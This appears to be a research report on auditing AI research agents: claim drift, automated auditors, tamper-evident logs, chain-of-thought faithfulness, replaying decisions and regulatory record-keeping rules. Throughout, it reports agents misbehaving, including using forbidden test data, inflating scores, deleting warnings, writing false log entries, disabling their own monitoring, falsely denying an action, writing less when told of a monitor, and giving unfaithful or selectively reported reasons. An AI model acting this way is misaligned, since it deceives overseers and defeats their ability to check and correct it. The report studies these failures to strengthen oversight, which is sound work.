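| Kosmos | Data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In another output that the summary pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In notebook output, not in the main results table |
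| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed several versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Warning about reused validation data deleted | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

A laboratory could therefore store everything and still be hard to audit. Queen and colleagues considered whether the altered claims had been easier for their own system, DiscoveryAgent. Other models rated the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among alterations of similar difficulty.

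A more important limit of the test is that every altered claim contradicted a record that still held the original value, so the auditor only had to find the contradiction. Real errors are often in the record too. In a study of immune cells, for example, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as related. A claim based on those families would have matched the record.

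Audit agents did expose that mistake when people used them to examine the run afterwards. In a different study, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite being told not to, and identified the round when it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the data source and ran the later rounds again. Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole run. These two cases are better evidence of practical value than the near-perfect score, although they do not show how many similar errors the audits missed.

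### Claim drift

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims that research systems had made without any tampering. Their own system, XCIENTIST, stores source passages, a history of each design and a contract stating what every experiment must deliver. They wanted to measure claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system still presents as supported and the source, code or experiment behind it. In slightly simplified notation:

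```
Drift(c, t)  if  c is in A(t)
             and r(c, B(c, t)) = 0 for at least one r in R(c, t)
```

Here *c* is a claim and *t* a stage of the research. *A(t)* is the set of claims that the system accepts as supported at that stage, and *B(c, t)* is the material the claim relies on. *R(c, t)* is the set of links the claim needs, and each link *r* equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. There are three kinds of link:

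- **Evidence to idea:** the cited source really found what the system attributes to it.
- **Idea to implementation:** the code that ran is the method the paper describes.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim as worded.

In the invented study, changing "little loss" to "comparable accuracy" without a new experiment was drift. The earlier change from "no loss" to "little loss" was not, because it followed a worse result and fitted the evidence. Wang and colleagues found a broken implementation link in AI Scientist-v2, which proposed a plug-in for an existing model but built a replacement for the whole model.

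An auditor may be unable to tell whether a link holds, so the audit measure counts those cases too:

```
audit claim drift rate =
    (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) ÷ accepted claims that need the link
```

Wang and colleagues applied this to XCIENTIST and three other systems, on three research tasks and for each kind of link. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and were the lowest in all nine comparisons. The two parts of the combined rate differ greatly, as the pooled counts show. Each item below is one claim checked for one kind of link, and the last column adds the drift that a longer search later confirmed.

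| System | Items audited | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drifted after a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

In the first audit, EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had almost the same rate of confirmed drift. EvoScientist looked far worse only because the auditor could not verify half of its claims. In the longer search, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra used the web to check all 198 unverifiable items. Among those from the three other systems, it found support for two-thirds and confirmed drift in a fifth. So an unverifiable claim is usually sound, but much more likely to be wrong than one the auditor could check straight away.

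XCIENTIST does better on these numbers, but its developers ran the audit, and the three links they audited closely match the records they had built it to keep. Each system also chose its own claims, so the systems were not compared on the same ones. Some rates are based on very few claims. InternAgent's 66.7% for one kind of link on one task comes from two claims out of three.

People also reviewed 20 selected items and kept the automated label for 14. They changed the other six to "supported", five of them after recovering files that the automated auditor had lacked. In that small sample, the automated audit was too harsh on the systems.

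### A thousand claims and one auditor

Half the projects or claims in the first two tests were faulty, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary work. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 claims in a month and 100 of them are faulty. An automated auditor is right 74% of the time on both faulty and sound claims:

```
faulty claims flagged:   0.74 × 100 =  74
sound claims flagged:    0.26 × 900 = 234
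all claims flagged:       74 + 234  = 308
faulty claims missed:    100 − 74   =  26
```

People now have 308 flagged claims to read instead of 1,000 claims, which takes 51 hours instead of 167 at ten minutes each. About three-quarters of the flagged claims will be sound, which makes the reading tedious and may teach readers to dismiss flags. Nobody reads the other 692 claims. Under 4% of them are faulty, compared with 10% of the original 1,000, but 26 errors will still go through without further checks.

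The result depends heavily on the auditor:

| Auditor | Claims flagged | Faulty claims among them | Faulty claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only, at the rates measured in 2025 | 446 | 47 | 53 |
| Logs and code, at the rates measured in 2025 | 348 | 78 | 22 |
| Right 74% of the time on both kinds | 308 | 74 | 26 |
| Right 81.5% of the time on both kinds | 248 | 82 | 18 |
| Right 96% of the time on both kinds | 132 | 96 | 4 |

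Auditing papers alone is close to useless, as the first row shows. About 11% of the flagged claims are faulty, hardly more than the 10% expected from picking claims at random. The last row roughly matches the score with DiscoveryAgent's records, so the saving could be much larger with current models and well-organised checkpoints. However, this saving applies only to claims that contradict their own records. Nobody has measured how often an auditor this good catches an error that is also in the record.

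Flags become less useful as the research improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were faulty, the auditor with 74% accuracy would still flag about 265 claims, and only seven of those would be faulty.

### Spending human time where it matters

A laboratory can let ordinary software check whatever it can, which is the easiest improvement on sending every flag to a person and ignoring the rest. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 research agents from 35 laboratories kept a register linking each of the 1.92 million figures they reported to its source file. A person taking ten seconds per figure would need more than 5,000 hours to compare them all with their sources, but a program can do it quickly if each entry identifies the right value.

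For claims that need interpretation, an auditor can query the trace one claim at a time. The question "Which runs support claim 23, and did any run contradict it?" has a definite answer that a person can check, unlike "Is this paper sound?" DiscoveryAgent's auditors normally have read-only access, so they cannot change the evidence. When a scientist wants a result reproduced, an auditor with wider permissions does this in a separate directory.

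Detailed logging has its own burdens, but tiered records like those Yin and colleagues suggest would limit them. A checkpoint after each query could serve as a middle tier. DiscoveryAgent's study of home insurance used 160 queries, so a reviewer could look through a list of its checkpoints in one sitting and open the few she needed. Trattner similarly wants researchers to keep a short record of decisions while they work. Queen and colleagues describe their system as expensive, and they did not test which parts of its record could be dropped without harming the audits.

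Some problems show up only across many runs. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding them. "Scout" agents read a small sample of traces and propose patterns, then "investigator" agents test each pattern against every trace in the collection and report how common it is, with citations. In one example, an agent answering expert-level questions had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers, and in 94 of those the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Someone who read only two or three of those traces might have taken each error for an isolated slip.

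A laboratory should also choose some claims for human review whether or not the auditor flags them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are headline results, meaning that a paper's conclusions depend on them. If the auditor flags these at the same rate as other claims, about 35 will be unflagged. A person should read those 35 and a random sample of 100 of the other unflagged claims. The sample will contain only about four of the errors the auditor missed, but that is enough to estimate how many it is missing overall. Including the flagged claims, the reviewer reads 443 claims, which takes 74 hours. Nobody reads the other 557, of which about 21 are faulty.

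Items with missing evidence need a separate process. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, a longer search by GPT-6-Astra settled 170 of the 198 unverifiable items, leaving 28. A laboratory could run a similar search and ask people to review only the items that remain unverifiable (28 in this audit) and those in which the search found drift (35). People would have even less to review if the agent had to supply its missing records before publishing.

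The claims sent to a person should therefore include those on which two auditors disagree, those that no search can verify, and any flagged claim that could change a paper's conclusion. The agent can correct flagged minor figures, and a program can confirm the new values. These rules reduce how much a person has to read, but they assume the auditor's errors are reasonably random. If the auditor consistently misses one kind of fault, all the claims with that fault may end up among the 557.

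### When the auditor shares the researcher's blind spots

A second auditor could catch errors the first one missed, but how many depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the example, another auditor that is right 74% of the time could examine the 692 unflagged claims. If its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's, it would catch 19 of the 26 remaining errors, though it would also flag 173 sound claims. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would catch none, and both auditors would have judged the 26 erroneous claims sound.

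The same problem arises when the auditor and the researcher are copies of the same model. A researcher agent that mistakes what is usually true for what is always true may write a false claim, and the auditor may accept it for the same reason. In an interview with *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett compares relying on AI throughout science to a monoculture in farming, which is efficient but can lose the whole crop to one pest.

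It is hard to tell from existing audits how serious this is. In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6-Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times, with access to both the paper and the working directory. Only 21 passed on integrity, which required meeting every criterion, such as having reported values that trace back to recorded outputs. Eleven of those 21 came from the agent running on GPT-6-Astra, the same model that judged them.

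GPT-6-Astra may be the most careful researcher of the nine, and its 11 passes out of 15 could all be deserved. But as a judge, it might also overlook the kinds of error it tends to make as an author. Repetition averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so four verdicts from the same model cannot distinguish between these explanations, whereas a judge from another company could.

Manglik and colleagues repeated their judging with GPT-5.4 because Claude Opus 4.6 had both powered the systems they were comparing and judged the reports. The two judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order on two benchmarks (correlations of 0.99 and 0.95) and in a similar order on a third (0.77). The ranking is therefore unlikely to result from a judge's bias towards its own model's output. However, models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes.

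Changing the auditor's method may help more than changing the model it runs on. In the finding about wrong mathematical models, the agent cross-checked its work in 19 traces but never caught the error, because each check tested only whether the numbers agreed within the same wrong model. An auditor that reads the agent's reasoning before looking at the data could easily make the same mistake. It would be safer for the auditor to see the question and the raw data first, produce its own answer, and only then compare it with the agent's. Maier's conclusion that the 936 agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code is consistent with this advice.

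Simple rules can also miss an agent's corrections. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tests programs that scan traces for particular behaviour. In one set-up, a calculator tool gives an agent a wrong answer, such as 5 for 2 × 3. A rule that looks for repeated calculations detects when the agent runs the sum again, but the agent may instead use 6 without comment. These silent replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the faults that could be classified, depending on the model. In such cases, an auditor relying on the rule would wrongly conclude that the agent had not noticed the error.

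A rule and a language model will tend to fail on different claims, so using both should leave fewer errors than using two language models. The laboratory can test this by planting errors of several kinds in copies of old runs and recording which auditor catches each one. It should include errors in the data and code as well as in the wording of claims. Otherwise it will measure only how well its auditors spot contradictions, which seems to be the easiest part of auditing.

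### Do people decide better with a trace?

We can't tell from an automated auditor's score whether people who rely on the auditor make better decisions. Queen and colleagues ran one of the few trials to test this. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and inserted 36 errors, leaving out any that seemed easy to spot. Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent that could answer questions about them.

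The researchers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors and missed more than 90% of them, while the others found an average of 0.25. The ratio of 14 to one depends on a single error, the only one that anyone in the comparison group found. Queen and colleagues also barred that group from using AI tools, so the trial compares people who had both an AI assistant and a trace with people who had neither. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the trace from that of the assistant.

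In one session, the audit agent withdrew an accusation after a participant doubted it and pointed to evidence in a figure. Human review ought to work this way, but it takes time and some knowledge of the subject. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 19 did not match an inserted error. Some of these may have been real faults in the original paper and others false alarms, and an editor would have to work out which.

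AI help does not always improve checking. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams checking whether results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams and detected fewer major errors. AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results, a rate that could still be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check. The study used general-purpose chatbots rather than auditors built to search a trace, so it does not contradict the trial by Queen and colleagues, but it suggests that an assistant alone might not have produced their result.

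Manglik and colleagues come closer to measuring decisions by giving experts different reports on the same traces and asking them to improve the agent that produced the traces. Experts with an Insights Generator report raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for those with the best alternative report. Since the traces were the same, the difference must come from how the reports presented the evidence. But the agent worked on spreadsheet tasks, which a program can score, while an editor deciding whether to publish a surprising claim about galaxies has no such score.

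A better trial would give reviewers a mix of sound and unsound papers by agents. It would randomly assign each reviewer to work with the paper and code alone, with an AI assistant as well, or with the assistant and the full trace. Reviewers would accept or reject each paper, and the researchers would count the hours spent, the sound papers rejected and the unsound papers accepted. The trial needs sound papers because, in the 2025 test, the auditor with full logs still flagged 30% of sound projects. A reviewer who deferred to it would catch more bad papers partly by rejecting more papers overall, including good ones.

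## Is the reason in the trace the real reason for the change?

A reviewer with the full trace and a capable assistant can still misjudge a paper if the trace is misleading. The trace may omit an event, such as the planner opening early results on dataset C before dropping the dataset. Someone may have altered or rebuilt the trace after the run. Or it may be complete and unaltered but record a reason, such as "no time", that was not the real reason for the decision. Standard techniques deal well with alteration and partly with omission, but a false reason is harder to detect.

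### Missing and altered entries

An append-only log relies on a rule in the logging program, and an administrator with access to the disk could still change the file. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The program hashes each entry together with the previous hash, so every hash depends on the whole history up to that point:

```
hash_41 = hash(hash_40 + "planner opens early results on C")
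hash_42 = hash(hash_41 + "planner drops C, reason: no time")
hash_43 = hash(hash_42 + "planner starts runs on A and B")
```

If someone deletes entry 41 a month later, hash_42 no longer matches. But whoever controls the log could recompute all the later hashes in moments, so the chain is convincing only if someone else holds a recent hash. The laboratory could send hash_43 to a journal on the night of the run. This would reveal nothing about the study, and the journal could later check that the log still produces the same hash. Git links successive versions in a similar way, and Yin and colleagues note that it could store their profile's records. Git also needs an outside copy, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history.

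A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this text. It does not show that the text is true, and it shows when the text was signed only if an independent timestamp comes with it. If an agent can use the harness's key, a valid signature does not show that the harness wrote the entry.

Yin and colleagues require that a laboratory be able to redact an event without hiding that it happened. The program can allow this by putting a hash of the content into the chain instead of the content. An auditor who later receives the text can confirm that it is the original. The program should add random characters to the content before hashing it, or a reader could guess a short entry such as "approved" and test the guess. Until the text is released, nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the hidden content matters.

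None of these measures can reveal an event that the harness never logged. To find one, a reviewer needs a second record that the harness does not control. If a computing cluster's own list shows 14 training runs and the trace contains 12, two are missing from the trace, even if the hash chain is intact.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked about 1,300 transcripts from a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents against a separate record. METR drew 100 items at random from that record and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash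 chain would not have caught these entries, because they were already false when the system logged them.

Few developers seem to protect their traces. Wang and colleagues surveyed tracing methods and found no mention of tamper evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing and provenance systems they compared. They also distinguish a record's source from how well the log protects it. A harness can observe that the planner opened a file, but a reason the agent states is only a self-report, even in a log that nobody can alter.

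### Tests of written reasoning

An explanation is faithful if the reason it states is the one that produced the decision. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text as they do any other, and it may leave out what influenced the decision, even though it reads like a transcript of it.

The usual test plants a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint mattered and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models often don't mention such hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test and found that the models' reasoning was faithful 69.7% of the time when judged by Claude Sonnet, but 82.6% when judged by a method that combined text-matching rules with another model. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency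 to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A laboratory should therefore be wary of any single figure for how faithful a model is.

Planted hints are also artificial, because the experimenter already knows what might have swayed the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reported unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted hints. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues searched ordinary prompts for the causes of odd behaviour. Their system changes one part of a prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names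 instead of working through the arithmetic.

In another of their cases, which could easily occur in a research system, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigation traced this to a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB, which did not appear when the model wrote in R or JavaScript. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests on models that answered without a chain of thought. They also found many behaviours in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict from the written reasoning, including some where that reasoning was unfaithful.

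Tools that interpret a model's internal activity may be no better than the transcript for finding its reasons. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent the output of three such tools and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of them than with the transcript alone. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The agent could only read the model's internal state, not alter it, so the result does not count against methods that do alter it.

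*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests whether the steps a model states cause its answer. The model reasons through a chain of facts, and the experimenter then replaces its internal representation of one stated step with that of a different step. If the reasoning says that Ann works for Bob and that Bob's office is in Leeds, the experimenter might replace Bob with Carol, whose office is in York. The step counts as a real cause only if the answer changes to York, since any other change could mean that the edit merely disrupted the calculation. Stated steps passed this test more reliably in the stronger of the two models. In the weaker one, they became less likely to be real causes of the answer as the tasks got harder.

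This is encouraging, but the tasks were synthetic and there were only two models. Evidence from a more recent model is less encouraging. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI's tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought. In one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it write much less. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on control over its written reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, although OpenAI says it limited this to keep the reasoning legible.

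These tests measure whether a monitor can detect problems, which is related to faithfulness but different from it. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. An agent studying training schedules has no such instruction, so its reasoning may be more informative. Still, a trace omits any reasoning the model didn't write down, and a laboratory that tells its agents about an audit may get shorter traces.

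Training may improve faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Reasons recorded before and after a decision

In the invented study of training schedules, the agent could write its reason while deciding whether to keep dataset C, or in a summary after adopting the new plan. A reason written in the summary only has to fit the decision, and "no time" would fit even if poor early results were the real cause.

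As an invented example, suppose the agent would write "no time" in its summary in 95% of cases if the deadline caused the change, and in 80% if the early results did. A reviewer who initially thought the two causes equally likely should then raise the probability of the deadline only from 50% to 54% after reading "no time" in the summary. In reasoning recorded before the decision, the agent might mention a lack of time in 80% of cases if the deadline was the cause and 30% if the results were. Finding it there would raise the probability from 50% to 73%.

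*Lie to Me* offers some evidence that later accounts leave things out. It compared how often models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and in the answer they gave afterwards:

| Model | Acknowledged in the reasoning | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
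| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

The comparison relied on matching keywords, so the percentages are rough, but for three of the five models the difference is too large to be explained by matching errors. An auditor who had only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have seen no sign that the hints played any part. A trace should therefore keep the agent's original reasoning as well as the tidy reason it enters in a form. This isn't always possible, because some companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning. METR's staff read the raw version on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI allowed them to publish no more than 30 extracts.

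A later account may even be wrong about what the agent did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely told a user that it had not taken an action. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company still had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour it was investigating. A reliable action log can at least show that such a denial is false.

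Reasoning recorded at the time still needs interpretation. METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that took part in the July incident and label their apparent motives for doing so. At least 86 showed more than one motive. METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and thought the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. It also noticed that the analysing model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading, which may have made the motives look better than they were. METR presents its account of the motives, which is the best available, as an inference from what the agents wrote.

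### Replaying a decision

A more direct way to test a stated reason is to run the decision again without it. Anyone with a checkpoint from before the change and access to the same model can do this:

1. Work out what the recorded reason predicts. If the deadline made the planner drop dataset C, the planner should usually keep C when there is no deadline.
2. Restore everything the agent had just before the decision, including the model version, settings, conversation, memory and files. Leave out any reasoning in which it had already started to decide, or it may simply continue from there.
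3. Run the decision several times with nothing changed, to find out how often the agent makes the same choice anyway.
4. Remove or reverse the cited evidence wherever it appears, including in messages that quote it, and run the decision the same number of times.
5. Repeat this with a harmless edit, such as rewording the instruction without changing its meaning.
6. Count how often each version leads to the change, using a rule written in advance.

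*Position* (2026) describes the idea behind the first step, building the altered case from the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning. The harmless edit is necessary because trivial changes in wording can alter a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues found stories in which the main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna after small edits to the prompt. If the decision changed after a laboratory removed the deadline, the laboratory would need to rule out this kind of effect.

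*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same three conditions on tasks where a program can calculate the right answer after every edit. It counts missing or unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit, and reports that this choice makes the estimated gap larger. A replay of a research decision would be clearer if it listed crashed runs separately.

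### Testing "no time"

In the invented study, the run on dataset C saved some early results before it ran out of memory. The shorter schedule had done badly in them, and the log shows that the planner opened the file. The planner then dropped C and gave the researcher's instruction to finish by morning as the reason. A reviewer restores the checkpoint and has the planner make the decision 30 times under each of six conditions:

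| Condition | Runs in which the planner dropped C | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Instruction reworded | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| Instruction removed | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Early results removed | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Early results reversed | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Instruction and early results both removed | 2 of 30 | 7% |

The deadline, which was the stated reason, made little difference. Without it, the planner still dropped C in 70% of runs, but without the early results it usually kept C. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. They leave out anything in between. By those cut-offs, the early results influenced the decision and the deadline did not. The reviewer now has reason to suspect selective reporting, although "no time" may have described the schedule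 accurately.

Models' answers vary between runs, so the rates are uncertain. With 30 runs per condition, a rough 95% interval for the effect of removing the early results is a fall of 40 to 80 points. The interval for removing the deadline is from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 32, so the deadline may still have had some influence. The reviewer would need four times as many runs to halve the width of these intervals.

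The test also shows what the planner tends to do in this situation, which may not be what happened in the original run. The planner drops C in 80% of runs with the early results and in 20% without them. If seeing the results never makes it keep C when it would otherwise have dropped it, they caused the drop in about three-quarters of the runs in which it saw them and dropped C (60 of every 80). This is a good reason to doubt the recorded explanation of the original decision, but it does not prove the explanation false.

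Removing one cause at a time can miss causes that overlap. If the deadline and the early results had each been enough on its own, removing either one would have left the rate near 80%, and only removing both would have lowered it. Hu and colleagues' formula for causal contribution has the same weakness. The reviewer should therefore test combinations, but their number grows quickly. Five possible causes give 32 combinations, or 960 runs at 30 runs each. In practice, she would start with the stated reason and whatever else the log shows the agent had just read.

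### The cost of replay

Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 on each investigation, which included between five and 15 experiments on fairly short prompts. A research agent may read far more text before each decision. If the planner's context contains 200,000 tokens, reading it once costs $1 at the price they give for Claude Opus, so the 180 runs in the example would cost about $180. That is reasonable for a decision on which a paper depends, but not for every change in a long trace. Rerunning the whole project 180 times would cost $2,700 even at $15 per project, the price of a paper from The AI Scientist. The reviewer should stop each replay once the planner has chosen a plan, unless she also needs to know how the change affected the final claim.

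Replay may become impossible if a company retires the model. METR could not rerun the main model from the July incident to test the motives it had inferred. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers could not access it either. A laboratory that expects disputes should replay its most important decisions soon after the run, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

Removing evidence can also leave a gap that the agent notices, as when an agent working with gene data noticed that the expected gene was missing. If the planner finds a reference to early results but no file, it may drop C because the dataset looks faulty. Reversing the evidence keeps the files consistent and gives a clearer prediction, so a reviewer should try both removing and reversing it.

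### Using reasons that may be false

Supporters of reason records can reply that a reason need not be faithful to be useful, as long as someone can check the agent's actions and evidence independently. This is true for many changes. When the agent corrected 87.4 to 84.7, the new number was right because it matched the table, whatever prompted the correction. A doubtful reason also gives a reviewer something specific to investigate. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* reports that OpenAI research from 2025 showed that monitors that can read a model's chain of thought can be far more accurate than monitors that see only its actions.

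The reply is weaker when the agent has left something out. In the example, a reviewer could confirm from the log that the planner dropped dataset C, and from an independent estimate that smaller batches needed another night. Every checkable part of the explanation would be true, but the deadline would not be the main reason for the change. A reviewer who stopped after confirming the estimate would be worse off than one who had no explanation and asked what the planner had read.

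She could lower this risk by reading the agent's reason only after looking at the list of files it opened. Laboratories should also avoid training agents to write reasons that reviewers find convincing. OpenAI tries not to grade its models' chains of thought during training, because it expects that enough grading would make them less useful for monitoring. When it accidentally graded them in several models, it found no clear loss, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

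When the stated reason for a change is doubtful, the best response is often to collect the missing evidence. Running the study on dataset C with smaller batches would take one more night and would show whether the claim holds there, which is what most readers want to know. The reviewer would not need to settle why the planner dropped the dataset. But the motive would still matter for the planner's other work, because an agent that drops datasets when the results look bad has probably done so in studies that nobody will repeat. Replay is most useful for those studies, or when the agent has used up a physical sample and no new experiment is possible.

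## What do existing rules require, and how could traces assign responsibility?

A rule can ensure that a record contains a reason, a date and a name, although the reason may be false. *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), a set of regulations from the FDA, which approves drugs, food additives and medical devices, has required this for decades of American laboratories that test the safety of these products.

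### A reason for each changed entry

Anyone who changes a data entry in a nonclinical laboratory study must leave the original readable, give the reason, date the change and identify the person responsible. FindLaw's *§ 21.58.130 Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* showed the same wording in January 2025. The FDA also requires the study director to document and sign the reasons for any protocol change, and it requires reasons for any correction to the final report.

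These FDA regulations have long required both a responsible person and a good record, whereas some writers in the dispute over autonomous research emphasise one or the other. The study director "represents the single point of study control" and is responsible for interpreting the results as well as for running the study. A quality assurance unit, entirely separate from the people conducting the study, inspects the work and checks the report against the raw data.

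The US federal regulation *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, published online in the eCFR, covers electronic records that companies keep for the FDA. A related guideline, E6(R3), covers clinical trials. It comes from ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, and took effect in the European Union in July 2025.

| Rule | Original stays readable | Reason for the change | Who made it |
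|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, laboratory safety studies | Required | Required | A named individual |
| eCFR, electronic records | Required | Not mentioned | Not specified in the audit-trail clause |
| ICH, clinical trials | Expected | "Where appropriate" | A person or a computerised system |

The rules on electronic records add to the older rules rather than replacing them, so an electronic record of a safety study must still include the reasons for changes. *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems* (Zwetkow, 2015) quotes the FDA on this point. Many companies fall short even of the weaker rule. Buta, on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, says quality teams often settle for logging who changed what and when.

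ICH's clinical trial guideline has the rules that most closely match the case of the missing dataset in the invented study of training schedules. Under the guideline, a trial's sponsor should decide beforehand which participants the analysis may leave out, and document the reason for each exclusion. Once the sponsor knows who received which treatment, it should depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and should report any departure. If the same standard applied to the training study, the paper would have to say that the plan once included dataset C and explain why the final study did not.

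### Two thousand corrections in one night

Suppose an agent corrects 2,000 measurements overnight. It changes 1,900 because an instrument reported the wrong unit, and the other 100 for various reasons. An append-only log preserves the originals and the dates with almost no extra work. The 1,900 conversions can share one reason, linked to every entry it affects, while each of the other 100 changes needs its own reason.

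The requirement to name an individual is harder to meet. At 30 seconds per entry, a researcher would need almost 17 hours to approve all 2,000 changes, so she would probably sign without reading them. She could instead approve the conversion rule, check 50 of the entries it changed and read the 100 exceptions, which would take about an hour and a quarter. The log should name the agent as the author of each change and the researcher as the person who approved the rule. If the software put her name beside every change, the record would look complete but would misstate what she did.

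An audit trail doesn't need to record every edit. In the passage that Zwetkow quotes, the FDA wants audit trails to cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". That would exclude most of an agent's edits to unfinished code. But one edit to an analysis script can change 2,000 results without anyone editing a data entry. A better test for agents is whether a recorded result or claim changed, whatever the agent edited.

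Most autonomous research is outside these rules. Under eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, the laboratory rules apply to studies that support applications to the FDA. They exclude basic exploratory work, such as finding out whether a substance has any potential use. The penalty would be the easiest part for a journal to adopt. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. A journal could likewise decline to consider a paper whose authors refuse to show an editor the trace.

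### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has no general rule about reasons for changes. It requires logs and human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.
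- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep its own logs for at least six months.

Article 26 would give an overworked reviewer a legal basis to demand much of what Passi and Singh recommend. But the minimum period for keeping logs is so short by scientific standards that a laboratory could delete a log before the paper came out.

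None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the new dates apply to both providers and deployers.

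According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Scientific research is not on the list, so most autonomous research systems fall outside the logging and oversight duties even if no exemption covers them.

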